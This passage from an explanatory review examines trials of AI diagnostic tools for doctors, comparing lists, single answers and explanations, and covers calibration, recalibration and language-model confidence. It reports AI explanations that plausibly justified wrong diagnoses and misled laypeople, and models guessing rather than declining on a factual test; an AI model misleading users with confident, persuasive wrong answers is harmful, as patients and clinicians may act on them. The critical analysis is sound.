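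McDuff and colleagues suggest that the internists used their expertise to filter out poor suggestions. On these cases, the filtering does not seem to have improved the lists. Specialists who did not know where each list came from rated AMIE's own lists as more appropriate than those the internists produced with its help.

Two trials from 2026 tested newer tools. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on ALLIANCE, in which 82 physicians in Germany and Norway diagnosed three rheumatic diseases from published case reports. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool with European approval for medical use, and half used their normal resources. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients.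 In a random selection of these, a tool from Medsys AI showed a list of diagnoses that changed as the conversation went on. One of the three authors works for Medsys AI.

| Trial | What the comparison group could use | Correct diagnosis anywhere on the doctor's list, with and without the tool | Correct diagnosis first, with and without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDuff and colleagues | Search engines and references | 51.8% and 44.5% | 25.2% and 24.3% |
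| ALLIANCE | Their usual resources | 49.2% and 39.2% | 33.3% and 35.0% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | No references | 74.6% and 62.3% | 57.0% and 47.8% |

In each trial, the tool increased how often doctors listed the correct diagnosis more than how often they ranked it first. No trial showed a clear improvement in the first-ranked diagnosis, and in ALLIANCE even the ten-point difference in how often doctors listed the correct diagnosis was not significant. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a five-item list raised accuracy by 2.5 points, which was not significant.

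A tool's measured benefit also depends on the comparison group. In ALLIANCE, the physicians given Prof. Valmed put the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases before consulting it and 33% afterwards, but physicians with their usual resources reached 35%. The tool's advantage was speed, at 94 seconds per case compared with 206. Average confidence in the Prof. Valmed group rose from 39% to 57%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 17 points to 24. The Spanish doctors had no other references, so their trial probably overstates the gain over ordinary practice.

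The Spanish trial also found signs of the harm seen in Japan. When the tool's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% in consultations where the tool ran unseen. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, but it is close to the 15 points by which the Japanese list shifted physicians' diagnoses.

Medical students have gained much more. In *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025) randomly gave half of 68 students access to a language model. Those students put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got the answer and none of the others did. The students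 with the model also did better than the model alone.

Students have more to learn from a list than experienced doctors, which probably explains part of the contrast with ALLIANCE. They also spent longer on each case with the model than without it (505 seconds compared with 287), whereas the ALLIANCE physicians sped up. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases before and after seeing a model's candidate diagnoses. Doctors with less experience of blood diseases scored lower at first, but the gap disappeared after they saw the candidates. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the cases a second time.

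### Lists for real patients

The best test of a list in practice is DDX-BRO, a trial of Isabel Pro in four Swiss emergency departments. Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, analysed results for 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. They chose these complaints because many diseases can cause them, which should give a list a good chance to help.

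Each department alternated between periods with and without Isabel. In the Isabel periods, a nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom. A resident doctor took the history, examined the patient, added the findings that seemed relevant and read Isabel's list of diagnoses before deciding on further tests. Nurses reminded the doctors to use Isabel, and the doctors failed to use it for only 40 of 559 patients.

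The main outcome was whether a patient was at risk of a diagnostic problem. Patients counted as at risk if, within 14 days, they died, needed unplanned medical care or received a different diagnosis, or if they moved from a ward to intensive care within a day of arrival. This measure is indirect, but it tracks diagnostic problems. When emergency consultants reviewed 100 of the records, they found a missed opportunity to make the diagnosis in 54% of the at-risk patients and 4% of the others.

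| Outcome | With Isabel | Without Isabel |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of reduced diagnostic quality | 18% | 18% |
| Different diagnosis at follow-up | 7% | 9% |
| Unplanned care within 7 days | 10% | 7% |
| Unplanned care within 14 days | 12% | 11% |
| CT scan | 40% | 38% |
| Ultrasound | 46% | 48% |
| No alternative diagnosis recorded at discharge | 79% | 78% |

The adjusted odds ratio for the main outcome was 0.96, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 1.30. This is compatible with Isabel lowering the risk from 18% to about 14% or raising it to about 23%. The increase in unplanned care within seven days was statistically significant, but it was one of many outcomes and had mostly disappeared by day 14, so it may be due to chance. Diagnoses changed less often with Isabel among women (7% of patients, compared with 13% without it) but not among men, and this apparent benefit may also be due to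 chance.

Isabel is meant to help doctors consider more diagnoses, yet about four in five patients in both groups left the emergency department with a single recorded diagnosis. The doctors may have ignored Isabel's list, or considered its entries and ruled them out before discharge. Scan use was similar in both groups, which suggests that the list seldom changed what doctors investigated.

Hautz and colleagues did not say how often Isabel listed the diagnosis that proved correct, leaving that for a separate report. Without that figure, one can't tell whether the list omitted the correct diagnosis or the doctors passed over it. A later paper from the trial, *Identification of diagnostic discrepancies as a quality assurance measure in emergency medicine*, uses the data instead to check whether changed diagnoses are a good way to find errors.

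In the University of Bern statement *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, Hautz concludes that the AI available at the moment "will not solve the problem of misdiagnosis". That claim goes beyond the trial, which tested one program in 2022 and 2023. The published paper is more cautious. It says tools that explain their suggestions or hold a structured conversation might have different effects.

A 2026 clinic study of AMIE in Boston used a much newer model but had no comparison group. The final diagnosis came first on AMIE's list for 56% of patients, so a tool that gave only its leading diagnosis would have been wrong for nearly half of them. Blinded reviewers rated the doctors' and AMIE's differentials as similar in quality.

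The study's high hit rate could partly come from the influence of AMIE's list on doctors. For 52 of the 98 patients analysed, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and many of these diagnoses were only the judgement of a doctor who had been sent the list. That influence can't explain all of the agreement, because the hit rate stayed high among the patients whose diagnosis a test did confirm.

Brodeur and colleagues also surveyed the doctors. In 16 of 60 responses, the doctor had not had a chance to read AMIE's output before the appointment, partly because staff had to send it by email. In 57% of the other 44 responses, the doctor thought the output had definitely or probably changed what they did. Physicians who supervised the chats warned that doctors might anchor on the list.

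### Why gains on written cases have not carried over

A written case removes most of the ways a diagnosis can go wrong. Someone has already questioned the patient, noticed the important signs and written them down, so the doctor can only make mistakes in reasoning. In practice, a doctor may also fail to ask about a symptom, and a list of diagnoses can't correct for that. Hautz and colleagues point out that emergency doctors collect information bit by bit, look after several patients at once and are often interrupted.

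Doctors also have to decide which findings to enter. In the comparison of the expert system with language models, three physicians separately marked the findings they thought relevant in a sample of the cases. Of all the findings marked, only 20% were marked by all three physicians, and half were marked by just one. Two doctors with the same patient could therefore give a tool quite different information and get different lists. A doctor who already suspects gallstones will probably enter findings that favour gallstones, and the list may then seem to confirm the suspicion.

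The patients also differ. Researchers pick difficult cases for experiments because easy ones would show no difference between the groups. The unaided internists in the AMIE trial missed the diagnosis about two-thirds of the time, so they had a lot of room to improve. In DDX-BRO, the diagnosis later changed for only 9% of patients treated without Isabel, which suggests there were few errors for a list to correct.

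The remaining benefit could be small. If Isabel listed the correct diagnosis for 80% of those patients, and the doctor adopted it a quarter of the time, the share of changed diagnoses would fall by about two percentage points, even if the list never misled anyone. A trial would need roughly 6,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, and more to allow for similarities between patients in the same department. DDX-BRO was about a fifth of that size, and its planners had hoped for a five-point improvement in the main outcome. Its results therefore make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

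Hospitals have other ways to catch a mistake. In DDX-BRO, the resident discussed every patient with a consultant before discharge, and pairs of doctors tend to diagnose more accurately than one doctor alone. The list therefore had to add something to what the consultant already provided. Tests can also reveal a diagnosis the resident forgot, as when a CT scan ordered for abdominal pain shows appendicitis. Hautz and colleagues suggest testing tools that list diagnoses in places where doctors have fewer colleagues to consult, such as local health centres.

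Two earlier trials with real patients also found no improvement. In Belgium, software that suggested laboratory tests made no difference to diagnostic errors among 10,663 patients of 280 general practitioners. In the other trial, a general decision support tool did not significantly change the quality of care for about 1,900 outpatients. Neither trial tested a modern language model, and the Belgian software did not suggest diagnoses, so they are weak evidence about the lists doctors can get in 2026.

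## Trials that compare output formats

A trial that compares doctors who see a list with doctors who have no tool can't show whether the same software would have helped more by giving one answer or by explaining its reasoning. To find that out, researchers have to show different doctors different outputs for the same patients, and few have done so. In the most direct comparison so far, doctors did best with a single diagnosis and a step-by-step explanation of it, and a list helped them least.

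### One answer, a list or an explanation

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that comparison, from the radiology experiment in which a five-item list raised accuracy by only 2.5 points. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2025) posted these results in March 2025, and a journal published them in April 2026.

101 US radiologists, with an average of almost 14 years' medical experience, each diagnosed the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had about 55 words of text and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a set of options.

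The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three outputs from GPT-4: a single answer, a list or an explanation. GPT-4 is an OpenAI model several generations older than those in use in 2026. For the single answer, they asked it to diagnose the patient. For the list, they asked it to list and explain possible diagnoses, and it gave five, most likely first, with a short justification for each. For the explanation, they asked it to diagnose the patient and explain step by step, which AI researchers call chain-of-thought prompting. The single answers averaged 63 words and mostly restated the case. The lists averaged 209 words and the explanations 189.

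In one case, changing the output format also changed the diagnosis. The patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain and inflammation in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and others in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had a melanoma that had started in the eye. The step-by-step explanation named that diagnosis, and the single answer called it metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma. The list gave metastatic carcinoma first, then four other diseases, but not melanoma.

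The table gives the main results. The last two columns show how often the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's, or the first diagnosis listed when GPT-4 gave a list. The ranges arise because the researchers counted cases separately by whether GPT-4's reasoning was correct.

| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Match when GPT-4 was right | Match when GPT-4 was wrong |
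|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% first, 80% anywhere | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the explanation produced a statistically significant gain over no AI. The explanation group also scored significantly higher than the single-answer group, by 7.2 points, and the list group, by 9.7. The list group made commission errors, giving GPT-4's wrong first diagnosis, more than twice as often as either of the other AI groups. The list group was also a little more likely to reject GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right.

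### Why a list can look complete

Spitzer and colleagues think the explanation helped radiologists check GPT-4's reasoning against their own knowledge, and so notice when it was wrong. They suggest that a list narrows the search. A doctor who sees five named diseases may consider only those five, even when none fits the patient well. *Medical diagnoses* (2026), a statement from LMU University Hospital in Munich, where some of the researchers work, warns that a list can seem to cover every possible diagnosis.

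The idea comes from research on fault trees, the branching diagrams that engineers use to show what could make a system fail. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, asked people to judge such diagrams, including one showing why a car might not start. When the researchers left out whole branches, people judged the remaining causes much as if the diagram were complete.

Physicians make a similar mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), gave physicians brief descriptions of patients and asked how likely various diagnoses and outcomes were. The physicians tended to give too little weight to possibilities that the question didn't name. For example, a doctor might give "some other cause" of chest pain a 10% probability, but give pericarditis, pneumonia and a collapsed lung a combined 25% when the question names them.

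Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch of a diagram into two made the cause it represented seem more important. Listing bacterial and viral pneumonia separately might therefore make pneumonia seem more likely than listing it once, even if the total probability given is the same.

This research supports only part of what Spitzer and colleagues conclude from it. They suggest that five diagnoses look more complete than a shorter list would, but Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to a diagram had only small effects on people's judgements. The fault-tree effect also explains why a doctor might stay within a list, but not why the doctor would choose its first entry. GPT-4's first entry was wrong in seven of the 20 cases. In three of those, the correct diagnosis was second, so a radiologist who treated the list as complete could still have picked it.

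In practice, clinicians sometimes choose a diagnosis below the first one on an AI system's list. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a 2026 review, includes data on 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians could see such a list. They chose its first diagnosis in 60.9% of visits and a lower one in 23.3%, for a total of 84.2%. They would have made some of the same diagnoses without the list.

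### How well the radiology result holds up

The most serious problem with the radiology experiment is that GPT-4 was not equally accurate in the three formats. The first diagnosis it named was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it gave an explanation, but in only 13 when it gave a list. Radiologists who saw the explanation therefore received more accurate advice as well as a different format.

By a rough calculation, better advice could account for nearly all of the explanation's 9.7-point advantage over the list. When the first entry on the list was right, about 88% of radiologists gave that diagnosis, at least where GPT-4's reasoning was also sound. When it was wrong, 63% to 80% gave the wrong diagnosis, so at most 20% to 37% were right. Correcting the first entry in three more cases out of 20 would therefore have raised the list group's accuracy by about 8 to 10 points.

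The figures on wrong advice also come from very few cases. GPT-4 was wrong in five cases with the single answer, seven with the list and four with the explanation, and these were not all the same cases. If the list's errors happened to involve patients whose scans resembled the disease it named first, radiologists would have followed it more often for that reason alone. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without any AI, and the matching rates include those mistakes.

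Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats by looking only at cases where its diagnosis and reasoning were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the explanation no longer had an advantage over the list. Radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with the explanation, 89.6% with the single answer and 77.6% without AI.

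This comparison shows only that a list and an explanation work about equally well when the advice is right. The percentages are consistent with as few as eight cases, and with accuracy that high, GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about which format better helps a doctor reject a wrong answer, which is where the explanation is supposed to help.

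The explanation also did better in a second check. The researchers kept all 20 cases and adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasoning were correct. The odds of a correct diagnosis were then about 2.8 times as high with the explanation as with the list, and 1.7 times as high as with the single answer. But this kind of adjustment treats all wrong answers as roughly alike. The researchers also normally counted a list as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere among the five. If they did so here, the adjustment treated a list with the right diagnosis in second place as equal to an explanation that named it outright.

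Other adjustments are harder to interpret. Spitzer and colleagues report that the explanation's lead over the list was no longer significant after they adjusted for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, but the same passage gives identical figures for two different comparisons, so it may contain a mistake. The explanation's gain over no AI shrank to 4.6 points when they adjusted for time taken and text length. The length of GPT-4's output depends heavily on its format, so this adjustment may have removed part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

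The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare reasoning with no reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues write that the list gave no explicit reasons for its entries, but their example includes a sentence or two on each disease, with reasons why some fit poorly. The explanation used about as many words on one diagnosis as the list used on five, so the radiologists may have benefited from more detailed reasoning rather than from having any reasoning at all.

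Spitzer and colleagues accept that a list may work well with a more accurate model. If the first entry is rarely wrong, habitually following it does little harm. But a single answer from that model would also be safer, so better accuracy alone is not a reason to prefer the list.

### Probabilities for several skin diseases

Showing several diagnoses worked much better in an earlier experiment. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. Participants assigned each image of a pigmented skin lesion to one of seven categories, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or an ordinary mole, first without help and then with one kind of support.

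The same image-recognition model produced three of the four outputs. One gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, one gave only the probability that the lesion was malignant, and one showed similar images with known diagnoses. The fourth output showed how a large group of earlier human raters had divided their answers among the seven diagnoses.

Participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the seven probabilities. It also improved when they saw the earlier raters' answers, but not when they saw the malignancy score or the similar images. Participants spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 on the probabilities, and looked at fewer of the images as the test went on.

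The malignancy score probably failed because it didn't identify a specific diagnosis. A doctor told that a lesion has an 84% chance of being malignant still doesn't know which of three malignant categories it belongs to. Tschandl and colleagues point out that the score could help with a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. The result favours matching the output to the decision. It doesn't show that listing seven diagnoses is better than giving one, because nobody saw the model's leading diagnosis alone.

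Showing only the top diagnosis might have worked almost as well as showing the list. Participants who changed their diagnosis nearly always switched to the model's top-ranked one, and they did so more often when it was far ahead of their own choice. But participants who kept a diagnosis that the model had not put first usually did so when the model ranked it second or third. Seeing it near the top of the list may have reassured them that it was still reasonable, which a single answer could not have done.

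Every lesion in the test belonged to one of the seven categories, so the seven-item output always included the correct diagnosis and the fault-tree effect could do no harm. The radiologists' list lacked this advantage, since the correct diagnosis for a patient's abdominal scan could be missing from it.

The benefit depended on experience and confidence. The least experienced participants changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases and the most experienced in 14.7%. Experts benefited only when they were unsure of their initial diagnosis. When the researchers switched the probabilities so that a wrong diagnosis came first, accuracy fell at every level of experience, even though participants still saw all seven diagnoses.

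In a small follow-up, the researchers tested whether the probabilities would change doctors' decisions. They showed 11 dermatologists suspicious lesions that the same dermatologists had earlier managed in person, without telling them they had seen the lesions before. In seven of 45 decisions about lesions that had turned out to be benign, the probabilities led them to switch from removal to monitoring. The number of malignant lesions they would have left in place did not increase.

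### When reasons help and when they mislead

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations while keeping the advice equally accurate in every format, which avoids the main weakness of the radiology experiment. An image-recognition model made the diagnosis, and the researchers changed only what appeared with it. Participants saw the diagnosis and the model's confidence alone, or with a heat map marking the parts of the image that had influenced the diagnosis, three similar images, or a written explanation from a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August, and an earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), gives the detailed results.

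In one experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 skin lesions was a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI diagnosed 10 of the 12 correctly. The table shows how the participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's diagnosis.

| What appeared with the diagnosis | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
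| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the largest effect in both directions, so it seems to have made people more willing to follow the AI without making them better at judging it. They trusted written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as low quality. In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the explanation wrongly described the mole as having signs of melanoma, such as two halves that did not match. An explanation like this can sound plausible to someone without medical training.

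The overall gain from the explanation depends on how often the AI is right. If its accuracy is a, the written explanation does better than confidence alone when

13.4a − 21.1(1 − a) > 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a)

which is true when a is above about 58%. The experiment's AI was right 83% of the time, so the explanation came out ahead. But this calculation gives every mistake the same weight, and a person who wrongly dismisses a melanoma may die of it. Most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles.

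In the other experiment, 153 primary care doctors gave up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, which covered a much wider range of skin diseases. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. When they saw the AI's diagnosis, their first diagnosis was right 21.5 percentage points more often on average, and at least one of their diagnoses was right 43.5 points more often. As in the list trials, the doctors often added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first.

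These doctors gained the least from the written explanation, at 17.7 points, and the most from the diagnosis with confidence alone. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation. But the gain with the written explanation was only about eight points smaller, with a confidence interval from 21 points worse to four points better, so the difference may be due to chance.

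Xu and colleagues also report that wrong advice barely affected the doctors' accuracy, and conclude that expertise protected them. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose, and a doctor who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another scores the same as before. A better test would count how often the doctors adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

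A comparison with 320 medical students, who diagnosed the same kinds of images and relied on the AI more than the doctors did, gives the conclusion some support. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know. For someone with less experience, the explanation may become part of the evidence for the diagnosis.

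Doctors who saw the written explanation were more confident when they were right and less confident when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with the explanation and 0.08 without AI. A doctor who correctly doubts a diagnosis can order a test or refer the patient, so an explanation might improve care without improving the initial diagnosis. The experiment did not study what doctors did after that diagnosis.

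Other research shows that explanations can raise trust without improving judgement. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, found that AI support made dermatologists more accurate, and that explanations further raised their confidence and trust in it. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people more likely to err when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Highlighting within the text had no significant effect.

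### Breadth, commitment and reasons

The radiologists seemed to benefit from written reasoning, while the primary care doctors did not. This may be because the radiologists knew enough to check the reasoning. They were specialists reading the kind of image they see every day, whereas the primary care doctors had only a photograph and were usually wrong without help.

The two experiments also generated their explanations differently. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 reasoned its way to a diagnosis, so a reader might have recognized a wrong conclusion by spotting a weak step in the reasoning. In the skin experiment, the image-recognition model had already chosen the diagnosis, and GPT-4 had to justify it even if it was wrong. An explanation written to justify a fixed answer is less likely to reveal that the answer is wrong. A tool meant to help doctors catch its errors should therefore show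 the findings that count against its diagnosis as well as those that support it.

The results on breadth fit the break-even calculation for lists. Showing several diagnoses is safest when they cover every realistic possibility, as the seven skin categories did. Most tools can't provide such a complete list, and adding "or another diagnosis" at the end may not help much, since physicians give too little weight to unnamed possibilities. Naming a dangerous alternative, or pointing out a symptom that none of the listed diseases explains, would probably be more useful, but none of these experiments tested either idea.

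The case for recommending one diagnosis is strongest when the AI is much more accurate than its user. The primary care doctors gained a great deal from seeing one diagnosis with a confidence figure, because the AI was right about 79% of the time and they were right about 12%. The radiologists were much closer to GPT-4 in accuracy, and a single diagnosis gave them no clear benefit. A hospital could therefore have good reason to use different formats in a general clinic and a specialist department, even with the same AI.

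Asking clinicians which format they like is a poor way to choose one. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made decisions about simulated medical emergencies with no AI, with a display that only gathered important information, and with one that also recommended actions. They ranked both displays as more effective than no AI, and more of them preferred the display with recommendations to no AI. But the radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment found all three outputs about equally helpful, even though their accuracy differed by almost ten points between the list and the explanation.

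A better experiment would start with one ranked list of five diagnoses for each patient. Some doctors would see only the first entry and others all five, and half of each group would also see the reasoning. The first diagnosis would be the same in all four versions, so the experiment could separate the effect of a longer list from the effect of showing the reasoning. The first entry would have to be wrong in many of the cases. Some of these would need the correct diagnosis lower on the list, to test whether a longer list helps doctors recover from a wrong first answer. Others would need to leave it off the list entirely, to test whether the list stops doctors from looking further.

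## Calculating probabilities and choosing the length of the list

Every rule so far for recommending one diagnosis or listing several depends on the tool's probabilities. The raw probabilities from diagnostic software are often wrong, so a builder has to check them against real outcomes before using them to decide which diagnoses to show.

### Where the probabilities come from

Older programs often used Bayes' theorem. Such a program starts with how common each disease is among similar patients, multiplies that by how often the disease produces this patient's findings, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose 20% of patients with a certain complaint have disease A and 80% have disease B. The findings occur in 60% of people with A and 10% of people with B. The products are 0.12 for A and 0.08 for B, so the probability of A rises from 20% to 60%.

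Neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and language models, learn from examples. In a network that classifies images, the last layer gives each diagnosis a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that softmax doesn't ensure that these numbers match how often each diagnosis is correct, even though they look like probabilities.

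### Checking the probabilities

A tool is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the diagnoses it rates at 70% prove correct. To check this, a hospital can run the tool on past patients with confirmed diagnoses, group the tool's diagnoses by probability into ranges such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and count how many in each range were correct.

A calibration plot shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of diagnoses that proved correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated tool's points lie on the diagonal. If only 140 of 200 diagnoses rated at about 90% were correct, their point sits at 70%, well below the diagonal, and the tool is overconfident. Small groups make the plot unreliable. With 14 correct out of 20, the true rate could be from about 48% to 85%.

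The Brier score measures, in a single number, both calibration and how well a tool distinguishes patients who have a disease from those who don't. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Suppose seven of ten patients have a disease, and three tools each give a probability for every patient.

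| Tool | Probability for the seven with the disease | Probability for the three without it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0.30 |
| C | 90% | 20% | 0.019 |

Tool A's squared error is 0.09 for seven patients and 0.49 for the other three, an average of 0.21. Tool A is perfectly calibrated on these patients but useless for deciding which of them to treat. Tool B scores worse because it states its predictions with certainty and is sometimes wrong. Tool C scores best because it separates the two groups.

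When a tool gives probabilities for several diagnoses, the Brier score for each patient is the sum of the squared errors. The score does not account for harm. For the chest-pain patient after the scan, it would be 1.74 if the true diagnosis were aortic dissection and 1.58 if it were muscular pain, although missing the dissection is far more dangerous.

### Recalibrating at a new hospital

A tool that is calibrated at one hospital can greatly overestimate the probability of a disease at another where the disease is rarer. Suppose 20% of patients at the first hospital have the disease and 5% at the second. The odds before any findings are 1:4 at the first and 1:19 at the second, so the tool's odds should be multiplied by 4/19 at the second. A probability of 70% then becomes 33%.

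This correction works only if the disease produces the same findings in both places. If the scanners or the referral patterns differ, the hospital needs outcomes from its own patients. A common method, temperature scaling, uses those outcomes to choose one number, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A T above 1 reduces overconfidence by bringing the probabilities closer together, without changing the order of the list.

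Recalibration can reverse a decision. If the tool in the chest-pain example needed a temperature of 2, its probability of embolism after the scan would fall from 88% to about 67%, while dissection would rise from 2% to about 10% and muscular pain from 10% to about 23%. With the utilities used earlier, the expected value of giving blood thinners would fall from +7.1 to about −0.5.

Recalibration needs enough patients with the serious diseases, and a new site may have few. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) took a model for diabetic eye disease developed on one collection of photographs and recalibrated the system on another. The part of the new data used to check safety contained only 65 severe cases. The selected system sent none of these patients to routine rescreening, which would have been harmful, but after correcting for the number of claims they tested, Li and Yu could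 not rule out an error rate as high as 13%.

### Confidence estimates from language models

A builder can get a confidence estimate from a language model in three main ways. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on medical questions about images, reviews the trade-offs between them.

| Method | How it works | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The prompt asks for a percentage along with the diagnosis | Poorly calibrated without further training |
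| Token probabilities | Software reads the probability the model gave to each piece of its answer | Needs access to the model's internals, and gets less reliable after training on human feedback |
| Agreement | Software asks the same question several times and counts matching answers | Multiplies the cost, and a model can repeat the same mistake |

Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are the same diagnosis, so the probability of either term understates the model's confidence in that diagnosis. If confidence is measured by agreement among repeated answers, seven answers of "appendicitis" out of ten give 70%, but this measures the model's consistency, not whether the diagnosis is correct.

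A model's stated confidence depends on the prompt. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) uses several prompts, including one for a single percentage, one for three guesses with a probability for each, and one for words that the researchers convert to numbers. The three-guess prompt is closest to a differential diagnosis.

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison, testing 27 methods of estimating confidence on 583 cases. The cases came from synthetic patients, real conversations between doctors and patients, and medical exam questions with the answer options removed. The researchers revealed each case in stages, from a single exchange or sentence up to the full record, and asked for a diagnosis at each stage. A good method should give low confidence early on and higher confidence as the diagnoses become more accurate.

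No type of method was best on every set of cases. Some ways of asking the model to state its confidence did better than the alternatives on the synthetic patients and the real conversations, but much worse on the exam cases. Sixteen of the 27 methods need access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot usually doesn't have.

Ren and colleagues argue that a diagnosis can fit everything the patient has said so far and still rest on too little information. Their method, MedConf, looks up the usual symptoms of the proposed disease and checks which ones the patient has, which ones contradict the diagnosis and which ones nobody has asked about. On the synthetic patients, using the open model Llama 3.1, MedConf was about 13 percentage points more likely than the 27 existing methods were on average to give a correct diagnosis higher confidence than an incorrect one.

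That result shows that MedConf is better at ranking diagnoses by reliability, but a treatment threshold requires a confidence of 70% to mean a 70% chance of being right. The result doesn't establish this, so a builder would still have to check it with a calibration plot.

### How often models guess

When a language model lacks the answer to a question, it can guess or decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

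Leading models' rates differed widely in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort.

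These rates are easy to misread because a model that knows more has fewer chances to guess. The last column of the next table shows the share of all questions that each model answered incorrectly. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the test's net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
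|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more. Gemini 4 Carbon gives even fewer wrong answers, but also many fewer correct ones. Models have improved since the first version of the test appeared in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

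Health is one of six fields in the test, which consists of factual questions and does not involve diagnosing patients. The rates are a reason to check how a model behaves when it lacks information, but a hospital can't use them to predict how often the model will guess at a diagnosis.

### Fixed lists and prediction sets

The simplest rule is to always show the same number of diagnoses, such as five. A list of five has four unnecessary entries when the patient has an obvious fracture, and is too short when vague symptoms have eight plausible causes.

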